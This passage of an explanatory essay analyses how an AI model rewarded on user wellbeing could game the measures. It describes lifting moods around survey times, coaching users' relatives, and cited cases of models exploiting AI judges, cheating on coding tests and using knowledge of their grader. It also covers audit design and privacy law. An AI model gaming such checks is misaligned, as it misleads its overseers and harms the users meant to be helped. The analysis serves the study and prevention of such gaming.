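| Held-out audit | All mood-lifting, which the audit can detect | All mood-lifting, which the audit can detect |

In the last row, training rewards only self-reports, which rise by 0.50. If real help had caused that rise, informants' ratings would have risen by about 0.38, but they don't rise at all. With enough informants, this gives the company a clear warning. The audit works even when coaching is easy, because nothing has rewarded the assistant for coaching.

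Extra measures in the reward therefore protect users only while those measures are hard to influence. A weak measure can even make things worse. Suppose the company adds step counts, which the assistant can raise by 0.60 by spending all its effort on nagging people to walk. An equal-weight sum would favour nagging. Under the lowest-score rule, with coaching at 0.40, a mix of all three tricks would earn 0.16. Real help might earn only about 0.06, because step counts barely rise when someone's life improves.

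Developers already have ways to train with a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the usual formal version, which maximises one main reward while setting minimum levels for the others. *IR³* (2026) describes a penalty that grows when bad behaviour exceeds a ceiling and shrinks when it is below the ceiling.

Another option is to stop rewarding self-reports above a certain point. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts an earlier method for finding such a point. Researchers first train models to maximise a score without restraint, then compare the results with a more trustworthy score to see where further gains stop helping. They then train new models only up to that point. To do this for wellbeing, the company would need a trustworthy score, which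 it could use instead of self-reports.

### Rewarding only part of a job

Economists have studied the same problem in people's pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone when some of their tasks are harder to measure than others. For example, if schools pay teachers by test results, teachers may drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

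Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not whether he works carefully, and the job is worthless if he takes no care at all. They prove that she should pay a fixed fee with no bonus for punctuality, because any bonus would lead him to put all his effort into finishing on time.

The proof assumes that pay rises linearly with measured performance, and that the contractor finds an hour of work equally burdensome on any task. It also assumes that he will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and divide it as the homeowner asks. Without that last assumption, he would do no work for a fixed fee.

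This is a good argument for leaving wellbeing scores out of the reward. An assistant that already helps people fairly well after ordinary training is like the contractor on a fixed fee, and a wellbeing reward could draw it away from kinds of help that the scores don't measure. But the argument depends on the tasks competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a stronger reward for the measured task makes sense when doing it makes the other task easier. For example, helping someone sleep better may also make it easier to help them with a quarrel.

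They also note that an employer can restrict competing activities instead of paying more for the right one. A company could similarly prevent the assistant from seeing when the next wellbeing question is due, or from discussing informants' questionnaires. In the example, these restrictions would reduce what the assistant gains from the tricks, which helps whether the company uses the informants' ratings as a reward term, a constraint or a separate audit.

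In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a designer whose goals compete for limited resources and a system that maximises a reward covering only some of those goals. If the system in this model settles into a final state, every omitted goal ends up at its minimum.

One of their examples is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the community's wellbeing equally, and the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose all four start at 5 and can't go below zero. If the reward covers only revenue and engagement, the system raises each of them to 7.07 and lets the other two fall to zero. The sum of the two rewarded amounts rises from 10 to 14.1, while the sum of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

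Their main theorem goes further and shows that the total can eventually fall below any level. It assumes that the reward never changes and that the system keeps optimising it indefinitely. It also assumes that an omitted goal can get bad enough to pull the total that low, and that extreme trade-offs between goals eventually become either impossible or not worth making. Real training stops well before that point, so the theorem doesn't show that every wellbeing reward will end in disaster.

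The model is too optimistic in treating the system as able to raise a score only by producing what the score measures. Adding informants' ratings to a wellbeing reward would reduce the number of omitted goals, but some would remain. For example, a user and his sister might both fail to notice that he no longer makes decisions without the assistant.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the system keep every omitted goal at its current level, so that any gain in the reward is a real gain. This would be an ideal constraint, but the company would have to know what it had left out. The second is to update the reward regularly so that it covers whatever currently matters most. Their guarantee that this helps holds only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

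### What happens when researchers combine reward models

Nobody seems to have compared the four placements using real informants, but researchers have tested sums and lowest-score rules on ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same reply. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) combined five small reward models and used a much larger one to stand in for people's true preferences. They generated up to 12,500 replies to each prompt and picked the one with the best combined score. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, picking by the average score eventually led to worse replies, but picking by the lowest score did not. The lowest-score rule guards against overrated replies as long as at least one reward model doesn't overrate them. Similarly, in the effort example, the rule favoured real help only when informants'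 ratings were hard to inflate.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion. They found that ensembles improved results, but that their members shared some errors, which training then exploited. When they trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers that contained lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. A model trained to summarise posts doubled the length of its summaries. Overall, the lowest-score rule did worse than the alternatives, including the plain average, though the differences between rules were generally small.

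Recent findings are similar. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains mathematically why averaging helps: training on a reward closer to the true one produces more real improvement. But averaging brings the reward closer only if errors cancel. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested six ways of using five AI judges to choose among 32 answers to a maths problem. On average, using all five worked slightly better than using one, but no rule clearly beat the plain average. The test was weak because only 3% of the model's answers were right.

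Extra judges add much less when they tend to make the same errors. If the errors of n judges correlate at r on average, the judges are together worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of .391 for nine AI judges, which makes them worth only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the test items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. By the same formula, four relatives whose errors correlate at .50 are worth 1.6 independent informants.

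Agreement between judges doesn't reveal errors they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove that if every judge overrates a reply by the same amount, their scores look exactly like those of accurate judges scoring a better reply. Only outside evidence can distinguish the two cases. The same is true of agreement between users and relatives if the assistant has influenced both.

### How an audit wears out

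Informants' ratings still affect the company's decisions when they are used only in a separate audit and not in the reward. When a version of the model fails the audit, developers will change something and try again until one passes. This also optimises for the audit, but more slowly than training on the ratings would.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a company audits ten versions of its assistant with 392 informants each, and none of the versions improves anyone's wellbeing. Chance errors in each version's average rating have a standard deviation of about 0.05 (1 ÷ √392), so the highest of the ten averages will typically be about 0.08 too high. With 100 versions, the highest will be about 0.13 too high, nearly as much as informants' ratings might rise after a real improvement that raised self-reports by 0.20. Afrin and Shihab prove that this error averages at most √(2v ln K), where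 v is the variance of the errors and K the number of candidates, provided extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The limit here is 0.11 for ten versions and 0.15 for 100. The company can remove this error by testing the chosen version again with new informants.

New informants won't help if the chosen version has learned to influence what informants report. Suppose nine versions don't affect what users tell their families, and the tenth happens to encourage cheerful messages home. The tenth will probably do best in every audit, however many new informants the company recruits.

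The same thing can happen without training, if developers only edit the assistant's instructions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for finding defects. A change to the system's prompt raised the share of its explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

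Choosing between versions is a much weaker form of optimisation than training. Researchers often measure how far a system's behaviour has moved by its KL divergence from the original, which is zero if nothing has changed. Wahi quotes a proof that picking the best of n candidates gives a divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for ten candidates. Some of Coste and colleagues' training runs exceeded 150, though they calculated this differently. Ratings used in an audit to choose between a few versions a year should therefore stay reliable for much longer than the same ratings used as a reward.

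Audits can also mislead developers about whether a check works. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers a checker that looks at only one requirement, such as whether a maths answer has the right format. Developers judge it by how well its scores separate successful answers from failures. Early in training, many failures have the wrong format, so the checker does well. Later, nearly all answers have the right format and the remaining failures are mostly wrong answers, which a format checker can't detect.

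A perfect format checker has an AUROC of 1 − q/2 on this test, where q is the share of failures with the right format. In one experiment q rose from .16 to .96, so a perfect checker's AUROC fell from .92 to .52, hardly better than guessing. If developers respond by retraining the checker on the newest answers, they can make it worse at checking format. Cieślak and Łubiński found that keeping earlier failures in the data prevented this.

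A company could make the same mistake with informants. Suppose informants' ratings reveal that the assistant is lifting users' moods, and the company trains this out. Later disagreements between users and informants will mostly have other causes, so the audit may seem useless and the company may drop it. A later version could then return to mood-lifting unnoticed. The company should keep the ratings from the version that inflated self-reports and check that any new audit would have caught the inflation.

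### Random timing, changing questions and secrecy

Keeping people uncertain about a test is an old way to stop them from gaming it. In 1830 Jeremy Bentham argued that civil service candidates would study the whole field if they couldn't know which parts the examiners would test. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse when this works. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do some of each of two tasks, but only the worker knows which is easier for him. If she publishes how much each task pays, he concentrates on the easier one. She can instead commit to choosing at random between two pay rules, each favouring a different task. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both.

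The employer must pay the worker more to accept uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published rule is better if the worker has no private knowledge or minds risk too little, or if the employer cares too little about balance between the tasks.

The condition about risk is a problem for AI training, which normally maximises the average reward. Suppose the company tosses a coin each week to decide whether to reward self-reports or informants' ratings. If coaching yields 0.40, the average reward is 0.25 for mood-lifting, 0.20 for coaching and 0.175 for real help. The order is the same as under the equal-weight sum, so the coin toss doesn't change which behaviour training favours.

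Asking users at random times is more useful, because it reduces the yield from mood-lifting. If a lift lasts three hours and the question can come at any point in a 15-hour day, a single lift works only one time in five, and the yield falls from 0.50 to 0.10. An assistant could get around this by keeping someone in a good mood all day, but that would be much closer to improving their life. With random timing, coaching earns the most under the equal-weight sum, at 0.40 against 0.35 for real help. The lowest-score rule now does much better, with 89% of the effort going into real help, even though coaching is still easy.

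Changing the questions can make coaching harder too. The company could write 40 questions for informants and draw eight at random for each audit, so that coaching users on any one topic would rarely improve the audit result. It should also ask a few of the same questions every time, or it won't be able to compare one year with the next. But changing the questions won't do much about an assistant that makes users more cheerful about everything when they talk to their families.

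Secrecy may also help, because Højmark and colleagues found that a model can act on what it has learned about its grader from documents. The company could keep descriptions of the audit out of the assistant's training data. It could also have a separate team run the audit and tell developers only whether a version passed, so they can't adjust the assistant to particular questions.

### The case for training on the check anyway

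An audit that reveals less lasts longer but gives developers less help in fixing problems. A failed audit might show that self-reports rose by 0.50 while informants' ratings stayed the same, but not which of the assistant's millions of replies caused this or what better ones would look like. Developers could retrain the assistant several times without finding a version that really helps. In the effort example, when coaching yields only 0.10, an audit only detects the mood-lifting, while the lowest-score rule replaces it with real help.

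Experiments in other fields suggest that a good check can be very effective in training even if developers use it sparingly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on school maths and rewarded it when an AI evaluator judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose above 90%, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get rewards by giving empty assurances that its answer was the only logical one. Showing the evaluator the correct answer for just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse, whereas averaging the judgements of four evaluators did not.

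*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that penalising a model whenever it was caught cheating during training also reduced cheating on other tests. On two sets of programming problems, the rate fell from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%.

These results support training on a check that the model can't easily influence. They support training on informants' ratings less strongly, because wellbeing has no known correct answers to compare the ratings with.

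A company could instead use some of its checks in training and hold out the rest, but if it divides them badly, both sets could share the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which researchers split their preference data in two, trained a reward model on each half, and used one for training and the other for measurement. They argue that this may have understated reward hacking, because both reward models had the same early training and so could share errors. Splitting informants at random has a similar weakness, since users who have learned to sound cheerful will sound cheerful to both halves. It would be safer to train on informants' ratings and hold out a different kind of evidence, such as estimates from sound recordings of how much time users spend with other people.

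Before putting informants' ratings into the reward, the company could test how easy those ratings are to influence. It could train an experimental version of the model solely to raise them, try it with a small group of volunteers who know its purpose, and see whether anything else in the volunteers' lives improves. If the ratings rise sharply and nothing else changes, coaching is easy, and the company should keep the ratings for the audit.

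## Privacy and consent of users and the people around them

All of these checks require a company to collect information about people's lives, some of it from relatives who may never have used the assistant. Sleep records, movements and a brother's opinion can reveal things a user would never have typed into a chat. Some of this information already reaches AI companies for other purposes.

### What an assistant can already read

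In July 2026, OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* announced that American users could connect their medical records and Apple Health, the iPhone's store of data from fitness apps and wearables. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the feature now also works with Health Connect, an Android equivalent. Devices such as Oura rings and Garmin watches can share data through either.

Suppose Ellen wears a ring that tracks her sleep. The data go from the ring's app to Apple Health and, if she agrees, to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* explains that if she also connects her medical records, they come through an intermediary called b.well. ChatGPT can then relate her sleep to her routine, and may contact her without being asked when it detects a new trend. Her chats about sleep can also create memories that shape later conversations.

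Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, some of the company's staff and service providers can also access the data to improve the safety of its models, unless Ellen opts out. OpenAI can disclose the data to comply with the law or as part of a business transaction, though it says it doesn't sell them. If she disconnects Apple Health, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has repeated in a conversation stays until she deletes that conversation, and disconnecting doesn't affect the copies on her phone.

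OpenAI has already changed some of these terms since the launch.

| | At launch, July 2026 | Current help page |
|---|---|---|
| Default permission | ChatGPT asks before using connected data | "Allow low-risk actions" |
| Training on the synced records | No | No |
| Training on chats that draw on them | No, whatever the user's settings | Depends on the user's general training setting |

The new default appears to let ChatGPT read the data without asking each time. Someone who read the terms carefully in July and has not checked them since would now be wrong about two of the three. A company running a wellbeing audit should therefore ask participants for consent again whenever it changes what it does with their data.

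Giving the assistant these records also makes them less useful as a cross-check. OpenAI's launch announcement shows ChatGPT recommending a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner because the user has missed a workout. The user's step count will then partly depend on whether she followed that advice. A company that wants to check an assistant against step counts should not give the assistant those counts during the trial.

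### Trusted contacts

ChatGPT also lets adults name someone for OpenAI to contact in a crisis, as described in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026). The user picks one adult, who has a week to accept. If software detects possible talk of self-harm that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user it may alert the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour. If the staff share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, without any details of the chat.

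These contacts receive alerts but don't rate the user's wellbeing. If they were asked to do both, some people would stop naming a contact, because a woman who wants her sister called in an emergency may not want her sister filling in forms about her every three months. The feature also allows only one contact, and nothing stops the user from asking the assistant whom to choose. The invitation is still worth copying, because it explains the role, and contacts can decline it or leave at any time after accepting.

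### What could go wrong for the user

An estimate of someone's mental health can harm them even if it is wrong. Suppose 5% of users are depressed, and a model correctly classifies 80% of people with depression and 80% of people without it. Among 10,000 users, it will flag 400 of the 500 who are depressed and 1,900 of the 9,500 who aren't, so about 83% of the people it flags will not be depressed. These errors matter less in an audit, which compares averages, but a false flag could do serious harm to a mother in a custody dispute if it reached her ex-husband's lawyer. A company can reduce this risk by deleting the individual estimates once it has calculated the group averages.

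Removing names from location data does little to hide whose data it is. De Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013), in *Unique in the Crowd*, studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people, with locations only as precise as the nearest antenna. Knowing where a person had been at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them. A colleague or former partner often knows that much, and the rest of the record could then show them visits to a psychiatrist, a mosque or a lover.

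The greatest danger to a user may come from someone at home. A controlling husband could insist that his wife name him as an informant, or make her share her location "for the study". If he can unlock her phone, he may be able to read the same records the company can. He could also threaten to give her a bad rating, which would frighten her more if she believed the company acted on individual ratings.

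Users should be able to remove an informant at any time, without giving a reason and without the company notifying that person. This conflicts with the earlier advice to keep contacting informants after a quarrel, but contacting a violent man about the wife who has just left him could put her in danger. The audit will lose some ratings, possibly the most critical ones, but the company can still count removals. If version A's users remove twice as many informants as version B's, the company should investigate, even though it doesn't know why each user did so.

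### Informants and bystanders

Informants take risks too. A man who writes that his sister seems lonely and drinks too much is telling a company something he may never have told her. A leak could damage their relationship, and if he expects one, he will probably write that she is fine, and the audit won't get the honest answer it needs.

The data can include people who aren't taking part. ChatGPT's health profile can include family history, so Ellen can record her father's bipolar disorder without his knowledge. Call logs contain other people's numbers. Sound recordings, which seemed the most promising way to measure time with friends, also capture what the friends say. A phone could detect speech and store only the number of minutes. That would protect the friends' privacy, but nobody could then check whether the voice came from a person or a television.

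Getting consent from everyone who walks past a microphone would be impractical, but a company can avoid most of the problem by choosing less intrusive measures. Asking Ellen at random times whether she is with anyone reveals far less about her friends than recording them. Her answer is still a self-report, but it concerns a plain fact, so it would probably be harder for a flattering assistant to distort than her rating of her life as a whole.

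### What the law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the use of health data, meaning personal data that reveal someone's physical or mental health status. A company will usually need explicit consent to use such data for an audit. Inferences about health can also count. In the *Lindenapotheke* case (2024), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data even if it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine. A life-satisfaction rating of 7 might not qualify on its own, but a depression score estimated from someone's sleep almost certainly would.

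The GDPR also limits what a company can promise informants. In *Nowak* (2017), the same court held that an examiner's comments on an exam are the candidate's personal data. By that reasoning, a brother's opinion of his sister's wellbeing is her personal data, and she can ask for a copy. The company might be able to withhold it to protect his rights, but it shouldn't guarantee him secrecy. It is safer to match his rating with hers, remove whatever identifies either of them, and keep only the pair of numbers. The company also can't survey him without her knowledge, because it generally has to tell people within a month when it obtains data about them from someone else.

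The EU's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, defined as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as their face or voice. Its examples of emotions include happiness and satisfaction, but not physical states such as pain and fatigue. The definition therefore covers estimating a user's mood from her tone of voice but not from her typed messages, although the messages may reveal far more. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, it generally treats such systems as high-risk and requires companies to tell people when they are exposed to one. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed delaying them in November 2025, so the date may have changed.

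In the United States, the main federal medical privacy law, HIPAA, covers healthcare providers and insurers but generally not what people tell a consumer app. Washington's My Health My Data Act, mostly in force since March 2024, fills part of that gap for people in the state. It covers information that identifies someone's physical or mental health status, including algorithmic inferences from other data. OpenAI acknowledges that some data it collects through its health features may qualify. A company needs consent to collect more of this data than the requested service requires, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. An audit is hard to describe as necessary for a chat, so it would need separate consent.

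Selling the data requires signed permission, except when the buyer takes over a company's assets in a merger or bankruptcy and follows the Act's rules. A user's data could therefore pass to another company without her ever agreeing to a sale.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services, and must remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. From July 2027, they must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information. The law gives operators a reason to look for signs of suicidal thinking in chats, so some monitoring of users' mental states will happen whether or not anyone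 adopts a wellbeing reward. It doesn't require them to measure whether users' lives are getting better or worse.

### What happened to Character.AI's chats

Consent given when data is collected offers little protection if the company later fails. Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would share nothing "without your explicit permission". The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office found the company's privacy policy "ambiguous" and thought it might allow the sale of at least some chats.

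Early on, officials from 39 states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on any sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) found that the standard contract for bidders contained none of them by early November. A week later, Character.AI chose an opening bid from Smirks and Pangs, a company that had existed for one day. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the $10 million deal placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

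In late November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale, and the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises their case. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The data included conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, linked to users' profiles and internet addresses. The buyer wouldn't have to follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests, and could resell the data. Character.AI had told users it didn't sell personal information for money.

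The package also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. These scores are the closest parallel to a wellbeing audit, because they were estimates made to protect people and became part of what a buyer would receive.

The final terms were somewhat better. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company named Smirks and Pangs as the winning bidder for its consumer platform, at over $32 million, and said it would not transfer under-18s' accounts or data. Adults' chat histories will move to the new owner. Character.AI rejects the claim that it is selling to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service and users will keep access to their characters and conversations. A court still has to approve the deal, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

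Character.AI has a point about continuity, since many users would be upset to lose years of conversations. But continuity doesn't require an unrestricted right to use what users wrote. Leaving out minors' accounts protects only the minors Character.AI can identify, so a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult could still have her chats transferred.

Deleting chats also does not remove what a model has learned from them. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, points out that personal information can sometimes be recovered from a trained model, and Character.AI's models are part of the sale. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered other companies, including a weight-loss service that had collected information from children, to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. European data protection authorities also list deleting a model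 as a possible remedy.

This is another reason to keep informants' ratings out of training. If a company uses the ratings only in an audit, it can delete them and be fairly confident that they are gone. If it has trained a reward model on them, it may have to retrain or destroy that model to honour one person's deletion request. Informants are especially vulnerable because they may have no account with the company and might never hear that it has gone bankrupt.

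### Collecting less

The simplest protection is to ask fewer people, since an audit needs only group averages. The earlier example with 392 informants per group would require inviting about 3,400 users in total, or roughly one for every 6,000 American accounts in the Character.AI sale.

A small panel will often miss rare harms. If one user in 1,000 develops delusions, a panel of 784 has about a 46% chance of including no such user (.999⁷⁸⁴). Monitoring everyone would find more cases, but it would also expose everyone's data, and most of its alarms would probably be false. A better compromise is to use the panel to measure average wellbeing and give all users and their families an easy way to report serious problems.

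With on-device processing, a phone does the calculations and sends only the results. Ellen's phone could report that she visited 9 places last week without revealing where she went. This removes much of the danger from data leaks and company bankruptcies, but it doesn't protect her from a husband who can unlock the phone. On-device processing also makes mistakes harder to find. If the software mistakes a night-shift nurse's hospital for her home and the phone has already discarded the locations, nobody at the company can notice or correct the error. Volunteers could let researchers check their full data for a few weeks before the company relies on the summaries.

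Differential privacy protects people when a company releases results. The company adds random noise so that any result would be nearly as likely if one person had answered differently. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection. Changing one person's answer can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1.

For one audit, adding noise to protect privacy reduces precision only a little. If 392 informants give ratings from 0 to 10, one person can change the average by at most 10 ÷ 392, or 0.026 points. The usual method (Laplace noise) adds noise with a standard deviation of √2 × 0.026, or about 0.036 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7, chance differences between informants already give the average a standard error of 0.086. The added noise reduces precision about as much as losing 59 of the 392 informants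 would.

The privacy loss grows when a company keeps surveying the same people. By the simplest accounting, the epsilons of separate releases add up, so quarterly results over five years, at ε = 1 each, would reach ε = 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, that is practically no protection. Keeping the total at 1 would require ε = 0.05 for each release. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 0.72 points, about twice the 0.34-point improvement (0.20 × 1.7) that the company wants to detect. Using new informants each time avoids this buildup, but the company then can't adjust for earlier ratings and needs about twice as many informants.

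Noise added after collection also doesn't protect anyone from the company, which still holds the original answers. Each phone could add noise before sending its owner's answer, but with ε = 1 the noise would have a standard deviation of 14 points on a 10-point scale. The company would need about 70 times as many informants, or 27,500 per group. For a wellbeing audit, it seems better to collect accurate answers from a few people and delete the answers soon afterwards.

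Short retention also has a drawback, because old ratings from a version that inflated self-reports are useful for testing later audits. A company can keep those ratings without keeping anyone's locations, messages or name. Pairs of ratings labelled only with the version and month would be enough, provided many users share each label and the company destroys the list linking the ratings to users.

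### Who agrees, and how watching changes them

All these protections rely on people agreeing to take part, and those who agree differ from those who don't. Lonelier people, for instance, tend to have fewer informants. Mitchell and colleagues list selection bias among the main weaknesses of long-term trials.

Some of the people it would be most important to include in an audit of an assistant would probably decline to take part. Someone who has come to believe he is under surveillance is unlikely to let a company track his phone. A woman whose partner reads her messages may refuse because she can't answer honestly.

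Randomly assigning versions after people agree to take part keeps the comparison fair among participants, but the panel alone can't show how the versions affect other users. If 10% of users join the panel, and version A raises their wellbeing by 0.20 standard deviations but lowers that of the other 90% by 0.023, the average user is worse off.

A company can learn something about the people who refuse by asking for each kind of data separately. Some users will answer a monthly question but won't share their location or name an informant. If version A raises self-reports by similar amounts among users who share everything and users who only answer the question, the panel is less likely to be unusual, though this comparison leaves out people who refuse everything. Payment would attract more participants, but a large payment could pressure people who need the money into sharing data they would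 rather keep private.

Being watched can also change what people do. Bravata, Smith-Spangler and colleagues (2007), in *Using Pedometers to Increase Physical Activity and Improve Health*, pooled eight randomised trials and found that people given a pedometer walked about 2,500 more steps a day than control groups. That increase is about 50 times the 50-step difference an audit might need to detect, although many of these people also had a daily goal, so the counting alone doesn't explain all of it.

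If users of both versions wear the same tracker, the effect should largely cancel out, unless only one version talks about their steps. Hiding the step count from participants would help, although people who already own a smartwatch are used to seeing it.

More troublingly, contacting informants could make users less open with them. A man who knows that a company will ask his wife how he is doing may start hiding his bad days from her, either to protect his privacy or to spare her from having to report them. Her report would then be less accurate, and he would lose support. No study of assistants seems to have tested this. A company could test it by telling some participants that it will contact their informants this year and others that it will do so next year, then asking both groups how openly they talk about their problems at home.

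### Whether long-term measurement invites surveillance

Anderson and colleagues consider the objection that tracking wellbeing over months is too noisy and too sensitive to use in training, and that doing it at scale would encourage companies to collect intrusive data. They agree that the difficulty is real, but reply that companies already optimise assistants for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives over the long run, and that nobody audits the effects. They would prefer a few privacy-preserving measures, collected from people who choose to take part, under rules that outsiders can examine.

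The reply is convincing for an occasional audit. A company that stores millions of intimate conversations, whether or not it measures wellbeing, adds little to the privacy risk by asking 3,400 willing people how their lives are going, and it may learn that its product is harming them.

It is less convincing for training. Rewards need far more data than audits do, and a company whose revenue depends on a wellbeing score will want to predict it better, which means more sensors and more users. Participation can also stop being a real choice if the wellbeing mode becomes the default or costs less than the alternative. ChatGPT's health settings changed within a few months, which shows how easily terms can shift even without a wellbeing reward.

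Anderson and colleagues also propose a wellbeing mode that would monitor users for worrying patterns over time, such as growing distress, lost sleep, or reliance on the assistant for ordinary decisions, and respond by slowing the conversation or suggesting outside help. This could identify someone early in a delusional spiral, which an audit of averages would probably miss. But it is hard to reconcile with collecting minimal data, because the assistant would have to keep assessing the mental state of everyone who uses the mode and store enough information to detect a change.

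Some users will want continuous assessment, especially if they have been ill before and know their own warning signs. Others may accept only a question every few months. A company should offer the two separately, keep the assessments on the user's device where it can, and let people turn off continuous assessment without losing the rest of the wellbeing mode.
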